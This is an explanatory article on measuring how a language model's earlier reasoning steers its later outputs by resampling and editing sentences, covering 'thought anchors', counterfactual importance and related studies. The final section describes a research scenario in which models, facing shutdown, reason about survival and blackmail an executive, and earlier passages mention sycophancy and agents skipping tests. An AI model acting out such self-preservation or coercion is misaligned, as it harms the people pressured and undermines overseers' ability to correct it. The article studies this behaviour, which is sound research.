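# Measuring how a language model's earlier outputs steer its later behavior, by resampling and editing its history

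## Why measuring a model's influence on itself requires changing its history

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. To produce a reply, software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again. By the hundredth token, the input holds the user's prompt plus ninety-nine tokens that came out of the model itself. Written out, the probability of a whole reply of n tokens is a product:

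p(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model's earlier tokens appear to the right of the bar in every factor after the first, so what a model has written can change what it writes next. The size of this effect has to be measured, and it matters more for longer outputs. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), this working averaged 144 sentences on the hard mathematics problems studied. Agents, which are models that can run commands and read the results through software, can go on for much longer. A careless remark near the start stays in the agent's input throughout. If such remarks steer later steps, an agent could drift from its assigned goal without anyone changing its instructions.

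A trajectory is the full sequence of sentences, turns or actions in one run of a model, with any tool results. A rollout is one continuation sampled from a fixed partial trajectory to the end of the run. Self-conditioning occurs when a model's own earlier outputs in the context causally affect its later behavior. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for past mistakes that make further mistakes more likely. Here it also covers a stated plan that the model then carries out, or a good step that leads to more good steps.

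*Shaking the foundations* (2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect the effect. A model that picks its actions by predicting the next action can mistake its own past actions for evidence about the task when a hidden factor influenced the actions in its training data. For example, programmers who skip tests are often working on throwaway code. A model that has learned this pattern and has just skipped a test may continue as though the code were throwaway, even though nothing else suggests that it is. The paper proposes treating each action, once generated, as an intervention, so that the model draws conclusions about the task only from the action's effects and not from the fact that it took the action.

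### Why watching is not enough

Suppose a coding agent's prompt mentions a deadline. The agent writes "speed matters most" early in the run and skips a test forty steps later. A reader can't tell from the log whether the sentence led the agent to skip the test. The same prompt and weights produced both, so the agent might have skipped the test even if it hadn't written the sentence.

Collecting more logs doesn't help. In an invented example, half of all tasks come with a deadline. With a deadline, the agent writes the sentence in 90% of runs and skips the test in 80%. Without one, it writes the sentence in 10% of runs and skips the test in 20%. In both cases, it skips the test equally often whether or not it wrote the sentence. The sentence has no effect in this example, yet in the pooled logs the agent skips the test in 74% of runs with the sentence and 26% of runs without it.

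*Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) splits the probability of some reasoning C and an answer A, given a question Q, into p(C | Q) × p(A | C, Q). Q appears in both factors, so the answer can depend on the reasoning, on the question directly, or on both. A finished transcript looks the same in all three cases.

What separates them is an experiment, and here a language model is a far more convenient subject than a person. Software can restore the exact text that preceded a sentence and let the model write on from there as often as anyone likes. A random number generator picks each continuation, so it does the job of the coin toss in a clinical trial. If rollouts that contain the sentence end differently from rollouts that start at the same point and go another way, the deadline cannot explain the difference, because all of them had the same deadline. (The two groups of sentences may still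 differ in more than the meaning one cares about.)

The common cause also appears in practice. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew a causal graph of instruction, reasoning and answer. They tested how the instruction and the reasoning each affect the answer by changing one and holding the other fixed. When they randomly replaced digits in GPT-3.5's reasoning on long additions, its accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 76.4%. When they kept the reasoning intact but added a hint toward a wrong answer in the instruction, accuracy fell to 22.8%. So on addition, the written steps had little effect on the answer. On grade-school word problems, the pattern was reversed. Scrambling the reasoning cut the same model's accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the misleading hint had no effect.

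Training also affects how much a model depends on its own text, though the effect varies by task. A follow-up paper, *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), found that corrupted reasoning significantly lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning, on all six tasks tested, and the accuracy of GPT-4 on two of them. On addition, DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 99.6% to 27.8% while GPT-4 hardly changed. But on multiplication, GPT-4 fell to 4.0% while DeepSeek-R1 still scored 65.2%. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether models depend on their own text without naming the model and the task.

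A common cause of a model's stated reasons and its answer can sometimes be located inside the network. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models yes/no questions and trained a probe (a simple classifier) on the internal activations at the last token before any reasoning. On most tasks the probe predicted the eventual answer with an AUC above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote often flipped the answer and changed the stated reasons to match. In one case the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

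However, the probes did worse on logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy the most, and in the synthetic task of *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe at the prompt did no better than chance. A model can also settle on an answer partway through its reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes models that keep writing out reasoning after a probe can already decode a confident answer. Text written after that point correlates with the answer but may have no effect on it.

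### Ways of changing the history

Researchers have several ways to intervene. Applied to the agent that wrote "speed matters most", they are:

- Cut off and force an answer: stop right after the sentence and make the model choose at once between testing and skipping.
- Delete: take the sentence out and let the run continue.
- Replace with neutral text: put a row of dots or an irrelevant remark where the sentence stood.
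- Insert an error: write in a false claim, such as "the tests have already passed", and let the run continue.
- Redraw from the same model: discard everything from the sentence onward and let the model write it again, many times.
- Move the partial trajectory: paste the text written under the deadline into a run whose prompt has no deadline.

The type of edit determines which question the experiment answers. Cox and colleagues tried two types on the same models. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with reasoning that argued for the wrong answer changed the answer far more often, in over half the cases for every model on a task about spotting anachronisms. Reasoning also helped accuracy least on that task, so the models didn't need their own reasoning there but still followed bad reasoning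 when given it. A researcher would have concluded that the text was irrelevant from the deletion alone, or decisive from the substitution alone.

An experiment with a language model agent shows why a control is useful. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a model walk through a small grid to fetch a key and open a door. They pasted reasoning from one decision into the prompt of another and forced an immediate move. The model gave 60% to 67% of its probability to the move that belonged with the pasted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made in that position. In a second test, they appended a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. The forced choice switched every time when the probability of the move the model eventually made was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when it was 0.95 or more. A neutral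 sentence in the same place also changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. Because adding any text can change the choice, only the switching beyond what a neutral sentence causes can be attributed to content.

Inserted text may also be something the model would never have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from what came before, and off-policy if not, as with a handwritten sentence or one from a different context. (In reinforcement learning, a model's "policy" is its rule for choosing what to do next.) In scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail, they found that off-policy sentences meant to discourage this had effects near zero, while sentences of similar meaning that the model produced when resampled had much larger effects.

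This seems hard to reconcile with the result from Okcu and colleagues, whose inserted sentence was also off-policy but worked most of the time. The most likely explanation is that their sentence named the move and they made the model choose immediately afterward, whereas Macar and colleagues let the model keep reasoning, which gave it room to ignore or overwrite a remark that did not fit. A forced choice right after an edit shows how the model reads the text at that moment, but researchers studying a long-running agent usually want to know whether the influence lasts, which they can test by letting the model continue freely.

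### Putting a number on the difference

Either way the experimenter ends up with two distributions of outcomes, one with the sentence and one without. Where there are only two possible outcomes, subtracting percentages is enough. Where there are many, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over possible answers a, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) × log( P(a) / Q(a) )

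This measure averages the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under P to its probability under Q, weighting each answer by its probability under P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose the agent skips the test in 50% of rollouts without the sentence and 80% with it. With natural logarithms, and the distribution without the sentence as P, the KL divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.19, so the order matters. The divergence also doesn't show the direction of the change, so a sentence that made the agent more careful could score the same as one that made it less careful. If an answer appears under P but never under Q, the formula gives infinity. This can happen by chance with only a hundred rollouts on each side, so the empty counts need a small correction. Bogdan and colleagues'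 "counterfactual importance", a score for single sentences, is a KL divergence of this kind.

### Where the experiments came from

Even before chatbots, researchers feared that small distortions would accumulate as a language model generated text, because models learn from text that people wrote but then have to continue text that they wrote themselves. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested this and found a limited loss of quality that did not grow with the length of the earlier text. The models partly recovered from distorted beginnings.

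Interventions on written reasoning took their familiar form in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers observed that reasoning comes before the answer, but that "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cutting off its chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asking for an immediate answer. In a separate test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight tasks, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did. Lanham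 and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent view of the model's real process to check these results against.

Later work criticized both tests. Bogdan and colleagues pointed out a flaw in forcing the model to answer early. If a crucial calculation always comes late, every answer forced before it will be wrong, so the test doesn't detect the influence of the earlier sentence that led to the calculation. Letting the model continue to its own conclusion fixes this.

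Inserting mistakes creates a different problem, because the model may copy a stated answer instead of using the reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the last third of finished solutions, and a small model's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the line stating the final answer but kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. Much of the original drop therefore came from the model copying the stated answer. This copying nearly vanished in the largest model Garcia tried, which had 32 billion parameters. Garcia asks researchers to check whether the model can answer from the question alone, where the format states the answer, and what corruption does at every position. The objection applies less to Lanham and colleagues, who had the model rewrite everything after the mistake, than to studies that edit a finished chain.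 *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter test, which swaps in the internal activations of an altered step and counts a success only when the answer changes to the one that step implies. The paper argues that, by this standard, text editing overstates how much models use their stated steps.

A different line of work began with *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes/no questions too hard to settle in one step, such as whether 9677 is prime. The models answered yes or no in the first token over 95% of the time, and when that answer was wrong they went on to justify it. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factorization 13 × 745, but when asked in a fresh session whether 13 divides 9677, it answered no. Across three datasets of such questions, ChatGPT rejected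 67% of its own false justifications when asked about them in isolation, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

This evidence is suggestive and the mechanism is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues never edited a history. Their fresh session removed the earlier answer but also asked a different, easier question, and they never tested what GPT-4 would have written after a "Yes" instead of its "No". Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, considered whether some topics are simply hard and produce one false claim after another. Even among responses that mixed true and false claims, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false if the previous one was false, across a family of models of increasing size, with the larger figures for the larger models. Chakrabarti then used a stronger model's probabilities to make risky word choices less likely during generation, which removed 35% to 74%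 of later false claims. This intervention changed how the model picks its words but left the first false claim in place, so it doesn't show how that claim affected later ones. Other researchers have planted the errors themselves. *Contextual Drag* (2026), for example, found that failed attempts in the context bias new attempts toward similar errors, even when the failed attempts are explicitly labeled incorrect.

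Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced redrawing in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They went through a response from GPT-3.5 token by token. Wherever another token had at least a 5% chance, they substituted it, sampled 30 continuations and recorded the final answers. The edits were on-policy because the model could plausibly have written each substitute itself. Most substitutions made little difference, but some tokens were forks, where a different choice sharply changed the final answers. On a question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common result until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". After that, nearly every continuation ended in the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Even an opening parenthesis could be a fork. The share of responses with at least one abrupt shift ranged from 0% on a coin-flip puzzle to 63% on a task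 of joining the last letters of names.

The method used about a million tokens per response analyzed, which limited Bigelow and colleagues to around 30 questions per task. A single token is also an odd unit for explaining why a model did something, since a token such as a parenthesis doesn't express a reason. Later work applied the same resampling to whole sentences.

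## Resampling one sentence of a model's reasoning

Bogdan and colleagues developed the best-known version of the method for whole sentences. In a summary, Bogdan and Macar gave two reasons for using sentences instead of tokens: a reasoning trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences, and one sentence often expresses a single proposition. It is therefore practical to test every sentence in a trace, and when one matters, a reader can usually see what idea it contributed. Bogdan and colleagues used the term "thought anchors" for sentences with an outsized effect on the later reasoning and the final answer.

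### Three ways to score a sentence

The simplest score for the i-th sentence, Sᵢ, of a finished trace is forced-answer importance, which builds on the early-answering test of Lanham and colleagues. The experimenter cuts the trace just before Sᵢ, adds text that makes the model state a final answer immediately, and repeats this to get a distribution of answers. The experimenter then does the same with the trace cut just after Sᵢ. The score is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

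This method takes little compute because the model writes only an answer each time. But it assigns no importance to a plan such as "Let me convert the number to decimal", because the model has no chance to carry the plan out.

Resampling importance fixes this by letting the model finish its reasoning. The experimenter keeps the trace up to and including Sᵢ, has the model write the rest 100 times, and records the distribution of final answers, p(Aᵢ). The experimenter then cuts the trace just before Sᵢ and has the model finish it another 100 times. Each of these continuations starts with a new sentence, Tᵢ, in place of Sᵢ, and their final answers give a second distribution, p(A′ᵢ).

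resampling importance(Sᵢ) = KL( p(A′ᵢ) ‖ p(Aᵢ) )

A plan's measured effect now includes the effect of the calculations it leads to. Each batch of rollouts is also used twice, because the rollouts that keep sentence 12 also resample sentence 13.

The remaining fault is that a model continuing from the same text often writes the same thing again in slightly different words. If the original sentence was "So that makes 20 bits", the resampled one may be "That gives 20 bits". Including such a rollout makes the two distributions more alike, because the original sentence's meaning is still there. A sentence the model was almost certain to write will therefore score near zero, even if much depends on it.

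Counterfactual importance leaves those rollouts out. Bogdan and colleagues ran every sentence through an embedding model, a small network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers (384 of them here) so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A redrawn sentence counted as different (written Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) if its similarity to the original was below 0.8, and only the rollouts that opened with a different sentence entered the score:

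counterfactual importance(Sᵢ) = KL( p(A′ᵢ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(Aᵢ) )

An invented case shows how much the filter can change. Suppose 80% of rollouts end correctly when the experimenter keeps the sentence. After redrawing, half the rollouts open with a similar sentence, and 80% of those still end correctly. The other half open with a different sentence, and only 40% of those do. Across all the redrawn rollouts, 60% are correct. With natural logarithms, and counting answers simply as right or wrong,

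resampling importance = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105

counterfactual importance = 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.382

If nine redraws in ten had been similar instead of five, resampling importance would have dropped to about 0.005, while counterfactual importance would have stayed at 0.382. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. Resampling importance is the effect of having the model write again from that point, which an engineer would want to know before running a second attempt. Counterfactual importance is the effect of the model writing something different there, which is closer to what people mean when they ask whether an idea mattered.

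The results depend heavily on what counts as different. Bogdan and colleagues chose a similarity threshold of 0.8 because it was the median similarity between original sentences and their redraws. About half of all redraws therefore count as different by construction, and the median doesn't show where a reader would draw the line between a paraphrase and a new idea. Sentence embeddings also tend to reflect topic and wording more than exact quantities. "So that makes 20 bits" and "So that makes 19 bits" would probably count as similar, though only one of them can be right. If so, the filter discards redraws in which the arithmetic came out differently, which makes computation sentences look less important than they are.

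A short follow-up, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, tried embeddings taken from the language model itself, but on only one problem, which is too little to show how much the choice of embeddings matters. The filter also shrinks the sample, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes noisy when few redraws pass the filter, for example fewer than ten.

### Plans and second thoughts

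The main experiment used DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Bogdan and colleagues picked 10 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions, that this model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences each, and running 100 rollouts per sentence produced roughly 288,000 rollouts in total.

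GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight kinds. About a third were active computation, a fifth were fact retrieval, and 15.5% were plan generation. Another 14% were uncertainty management, which covers expressions of doubt and backtracking such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier". The rest set up the problem, combined results, checked earlier steps or stated the final answer.

Planning and uncertainty management sentences had higher counterfactual importance than computation and fact retrieval sentences, but computation sentences mattered most when importance was measured by forced answers. The two rankings are compatible because forced answers change when a calculation produces a new result, and an earlier decision may already have made that calculation nearly inevitable. Bogdan and colleagues conclude that the sentences that organize the reasoning determine where it goes, and that the computation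 mostly carries out what those sentences started. They found the same pattern when they repeated the resampling on a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

However, the filter leaves fewer rollouts for computation sentences than for planning or uncertainty sentences, because resampling a computation usually produced much the same sentence, while resampling the others often changed the meaning. The smaller samples are unlikely to explain computation's low scores, since chance differences between two samples tend to raise the KL divergence. The embedding model's probable insensitivity to numbers could explain part of the low scores. Testing this would only require a filter that treats two sentences with different results as different.

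The labels are also rough. In one trace, GPT-4o labeled "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted" as plan generation, although the sentence proposes an explanation. A classifier trained on the reasoning model's internal activations predicted the labels fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.71 (1 is perfect). So the categories correspond to something consistent in the text, even if their names don't always fit.

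The choice of problems matters more. If a model solves a problem every time, no sentence can change the distribution of answers by much, so Bogdan and colleagues had good reason to look for problems the model solves only some of the time. But those are the problems where a single sentence can change the answers most, so their traces are poor evidence of how often a decisive sentence turns up in ordinary use.

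### A wrong answer and how the model left it

One of the 10 problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which gives 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

In the trace that Bogdan and colleagues studied most closely, the model uses the shortcut and wrongly gives 20 bits in sentence 11. In sentence 12 it says it should check this, either by converting the number or by looking for leading zeros. Sentence 13 includes "maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal". The model calculates 419,430, notes that this is between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and gets 19 bits in sentence 41. It then spends about 30 sentences on the conflict between 19 and 20 before settling on 19.

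The share of rollouts that end correctly falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13. No other sentence in the trace has a higher counterfactual importance. The jump doesn't appear in the forced answers, because when the model has just written sentence 13, the only answer in its text is still 20. The model doesn't state 19 bits as an answer for another 28 sentences.

Bogdan and colleagues printed five of the model's redraws of sentence 13. "Let me try converting the number to decimal first" and "Let me try converting the number step by step" both led to correct answers. "Let me think about the conversion process" led to a wrong answer, as did a redraw that began with the first digit and wrote it out as 0110, including the leading zero. The redraw about converting to decimal proposes nearly the same thing as the original, so it is the kind of sentence the filter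 is supposed to remove.

The same trace also shows a limit of testing one sentence at a time. After reaching 19, the model writes that it had earlier thought 20, that the calculation now gives 19, that there is a discrepancy, and that it must have made a mistake. Replacing the last sentence leaves the other three in place, so the model will probably recheck its work anyway. Each sentence after the first can therefore get a low score even if the four together cause the recheck. Resampling the first sentence has a similar problem, because the model may point out the conflict one sentence later. A high score is therefore good evidence that a sentence mattered, but a low score is much weaker evidence that its content didn't. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle outcomes with several sufficient causes. Macar and colleagues designed a separate measure for content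 that comes back after removal.

### Links between sentences

The rollouts can also show how one sentence affects another. To measure the influence of sentence i on a later sentence j, Bogdan and colleagues took the rollouts that kept sentence i and counted how many contained a sentence similar to j, using the same threshold of 0.8. They did the same for the rollouts that redrew sentence i, and subtracted:

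importance(i → j) = share with a match to j when i stays − share with a match to j when the model redraws i

A positive value means that sentence i made sentence j more likely, and a negative value that it made j less likely.

One example is a problem that asks how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The right answer is 90. The model counts 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so it gets 187 − 98 = 89. In the matrix of links between sentences, that subtraction raises the chance of the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 24 percentage points. The remark in turn raises the chance that the model announces a review of every step by 32 points. Late in the trace, the model decides to recheck the hundreds place, which it had already counted correctly, and this decision makes the sentence giving its final, wrong answer 41 points more likely.

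The measure counts a match anywhere in the rollout, so longer rollouts have more chances to contain one. A sentence that only makes the reasoning longer could therefore appear to promote stock phrases like "let me check that again" without any closer connection to them.

As a check, Bogdan and colleagues intervened inside the network. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens when processing a later one. They blocked all attention to one sentence, ran the model over the rest of the original trace without generating new text, and recorded how much its predictions changed at each later token. The average change over a later sentence's tokens measures how strongly the blocked sentence affects that later sentence. In the base-16 trace, this method linked the decision to recheck (sentence 12) with the discovery of the discrepancy (sentence 43), and linked both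 with the discussion that explains the discrepancy away (sentences 65 and 66).

Link strengths measured by blocking attention and by resampling had a mean rank correlation of 0.20 across traces, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.20 means that the two methods agree on which of two randomly chosen links is stronger about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For nearby sentences, the figure is about 62%. The methods seem to measure something in common, but their agreement is too weak for one to replace the other.

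The two methods should disagree somewhat because they estimate different things. Blocking attention holds the later text fixed, so it captures only the direct effect of one sentence on another. Resampling also lets the text between them change, so it captures the total effect. For example, if a plan prompts a calculation and the model then uses the result, the plan may have a large total effect on the conclusion but almost no direct effect. The two effects should differ most for sentences that are far apart, and the correlation between the methods is lower when those sentences are included. Noise in both measures lowers it further. Bogdan and colleagues point out that blocking attention also gives the network a kind of input that was absent from its training.

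Agreement between methods about neighboring sentences may also mean less than it seems, because two methods can agree on a link that isn't a step in an argument. In *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day course project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied these methods to invented criminal cases. They deleted sentences instead of blocking attention to them, and found that the strongest links were between adjacent sentences. One link connected sentences 16 apart, but both contained "The prosecution says" and "the threshold", so the model may just have been repeating words.

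*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) raises a different objection to the attention check. The check records any shift in the model's predictions at the position of a later sentence, even if the shift didn't change the probability of the sentence the model actually wrote. It also removes only one sentence at a time, so it has the same trouble with sentences that duplicate each other. The paper's method, AttriCoT, estimates how much each earlier part of a trace contributed to the log probability of the text that followed, and it can combine several removals. The paper reports that AttriCoT's attributions were more faithful to the models' behavior than those of alternative methods in tests on four reasoning models and five datasets. It also criticizes resampling for yielding no links between individual parts of a trace, but the sentence-to-sentence measure does yield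 such links. Its complaint that resampling is "less local" is fair if the goal is to explain the text already written, but resampling lets the text change in order to predict what the model would have done otherwise.

Bogdan and colleagues also examined attention, which takes less compute to measure than rollouts but, on their evidence, can't replace them. Some attention heads (small components that each direct attention in their own way) concentrate on a few earlier sentences throughout the later reasoning. The attention a sentence got from these "receiver heads" correlated with its effect on later sentences in the resampling data, but only at 0.22. Disabling 512 of them, over a quarter of the model's heads, cut accuracy from 64% to 28%. Disabling as many other heads cut it to 37%, so the receiver heads matter somewhat more than the rest. In the legal cases, most thought anchors received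 below-average attention.

### Newer models and other subjects

The closest thing to a replication on newer models comes from Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They studied Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, mostly with the models' "thinking" mode off, and ran 50 rollouts at every step. A step was a block of text between blank lines. They measured what reinforcement learning calls an advantage:

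advantage of a step = P(original answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(original answer | trace up to just before it)

This advantage is close to resampling importance, but it has a sign and doesn't filter for meaning. In the invented example above, if the original answer was correct, the advantage is 80% − 60%, or +20 percentage points.

Unlike KL divergences, the advantages along a trace add up to the total change in probability from start to finish, because the probability after one step is also the probability before the next. If a model begins with a 50% chance of giving its eventual answer and ends at 100%, the advantages sum to 50 points. At most four steps can then add more than 10 points each, unless other steps lower the probability. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that steps with an effect of over 10 points are fairly rare in traces that can run to hundreds of steps.

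Du and colleagues also guarded more strictly against false positives. Testing each sentence of a 144-sentence trace separately at the usual 5% level would produce about seven false positives even if no sentence had a real effect. They instead looked for lasting jumps in the probability and kept a step only if they were at least 95% sure that its effect exceeded 10 percentage points.

Their results support half of the original finding. In traces that ended correctly, uncertainty management was among the most often consequential kinds of step, with thinking mode on or off. But with thinking on, active computation was also among them. The missing filter may explain this, since redraws with different arithmetic stay in the comparison. So may the larger steps, because a paragraph can contain both a plan and the calculation that follows. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, the step stating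 the final answer was most often consequential. Du and colleagues suggest that the model without thinking mode often invents a wrong answer at the very end.

The ranking changes further in other subjects. In the legal cases, JeaniceK and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model decide between guilty and innocent, and selected 18 cases on which verdicts were split. The thought anchors were mostly fact retrieval. The researchers suspect that a verdict depends on collecting and weighing facts, whereas a mathematics problem depends on choosing a strategy. That's plausible, but fact retrieval was common throughout the traces, so it would supply many of the top sentences even if a typical fact-retrieval sentence had no special influence.

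*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) reports that changing the prompt alone can change which kinds of sentences are anchors. On problems with premises that contradict common knowledge, the anchors were mainly fact retrieval and uncertainty management. When the prompt had models first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, the anchors were mainly planning and computation, and accuracy improved. The finding that planning sentences matter most is therefore a result about two models on hard mathematics. The broader finding that a few sentences have much of the influence has held up better.

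How often a response contains a consequential step depends on the difficulty of the problem. Du and colleagues found at least one in nearly every response to the hard AIME competition problems, but in a lower proportion of responses to easier sets, including a sample of MATH itself. For the smallest model, 24% of responses were more likely than not to end correctly at every step, from the first onward, and thinking mode raised that share to 61%. A rollout from the first step includes all the reasoning the model goes on to write. A high starting probability therefore means that most ways of reasoning about the problem lead to the answer, and the model may still need to take one of them. The data don't support Du and colleagues' interpretation that these problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

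Reading a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for resampling it. In one geometry solution, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and, 85 steps later, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The first remark had no effect on the chance of reaching its final answer. The second led the model to find a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text, the more capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the data. Training a model specifically for this task helped a lot on traces with wrong answers but much less on traces with right ones.

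*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) extends the method from right and wrong answers to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken. The study used over 200,000 rollouts from four reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to find sentences where a model commits to the user's view, and whose removal moves the reasoning back toward the correct answer. Classifiers reading the models' activations detected these sentences with 74% to 85% balanced accuracy. The sycophancy built up gradually as the model wrote, rather than being settled by the prompt. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary mistakes. With thinking mode on, the model moved toward its wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. Gradual change is hard to study one sentence at a time, because twenty sentences can together decide the outcome even if each moves it by only two points, too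 little to distinguish from noise.

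## Keeping an idea out of the reasoning, and moving reasoning to another prompt

Suppose an experimenter removes "speed matters most" from a coding agent's reasoning, and six sentences later the agent writes "there isn't much time, so a quick fix is best". Counterfactual importance counts this rollout as lacking the idea, because that classification is based only on the first resampled sentence. The more often a model restates an idea this way, the more the rollouts resemble the original trace, and the less the idea seems to matter.

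Deleting a step from a finished trace has a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), the researchers altered one step at a time in four ways, including deletion. The four alterations had highly correlated effects and didn't reveal distinct types of step. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model can still get the right answer from other steps. Those steps are already in the text, whereas in resampling the model writes the substitutes afresh, so the experimenter can keep removing them.

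### Removing an idea until it stays away

Macar and colleagues turned this into a measure called resilience. For a sentence Sᵢ, the procedure is:

1. Cut the trace just before Sᵢ and have the model write the rest again.
2. Compare every new sentence with Sᵢ and find the most similar one.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold (again the median), add one to a count, cut the new trace just before that sentence, and have the model write on from there.
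4. Stop when no new sentence passes the threshold, or when the count reaches a preset maximum.

The final count is the sentence's resilience. If the agent returns to the idea of speed twice and then drops it, the count is two. (Macar and colleagues' prose defines resilience as the number of removals needed, which would make it three, but their pseudocode counts only the removals that the idea survives.)

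The score depends on a sentence's position and on the matching procedure, as well as on how strongly the model tends toward an idea. When a sentence is near the end of a trace, little text follows in which its content could reappear. And because the procedure jumps to the closest match in the new text, it leaves in place any looser restatement that comes before that match.

The second measure, counterfactual++ importance, is stricter about this. It keeps only the rollouts in which nothing similar to Sᵢ appears at any later point. With Tⱼ for the j-th sentence of the new trace,

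counterfactual++ importance(Sᵢ) = KL( p(A′ᵢ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(Aᵢ) )

If half of the rollouts that open with a different sentence return to the idea later, ordinary counterfactual importance still includes them, which makes the idea's effect look smaller. Counterfactual++ importance uses only the rollouts that never return to the idea.

Leaving out the other half is fair only if the two halves are alike in everything except the idea, which isn't guaranteed. The filter depends on text the model wrote after the intervention, which statisticians call conditioning on a post-treatment variable. An agent that happens to turn cautious will tend both to avoid mentioning speed again and to run the test. Filtering then makes the effect of the caution look like an effect of the idea's absence.

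The error can be large. Suppose half of all rollouts end in blackmail whether or not a sentence about a plan to blackmail someone is removed. A model that is about to blackmail someone usually writes the plan down, so say that 90% of the blackmail rollouts contain a similar sentence, and 10% of the others do. Out of every 100 rollouts, the filter keeps 5 that end in blackmail and 45 that don't. Blackmail then appears to fall from 50% to 10%, which gives the sentence a counterfactual++ importance of about 0.37.

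### Talk of survival in a blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues used both measures on a scenario adapted from earlier research at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional consulting firm. Company emails reveal that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m., seven minutes after the session starts, and install a replacement with different priorities. They also reveal that Kyle is having an affair.

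The experiment covered four open-weight reasoning models: two Qwen models, a Nemotron model based on Llama, and a version of DeepSeek-R1. For each model, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labeled each sentence by its role, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing a wish to survive.

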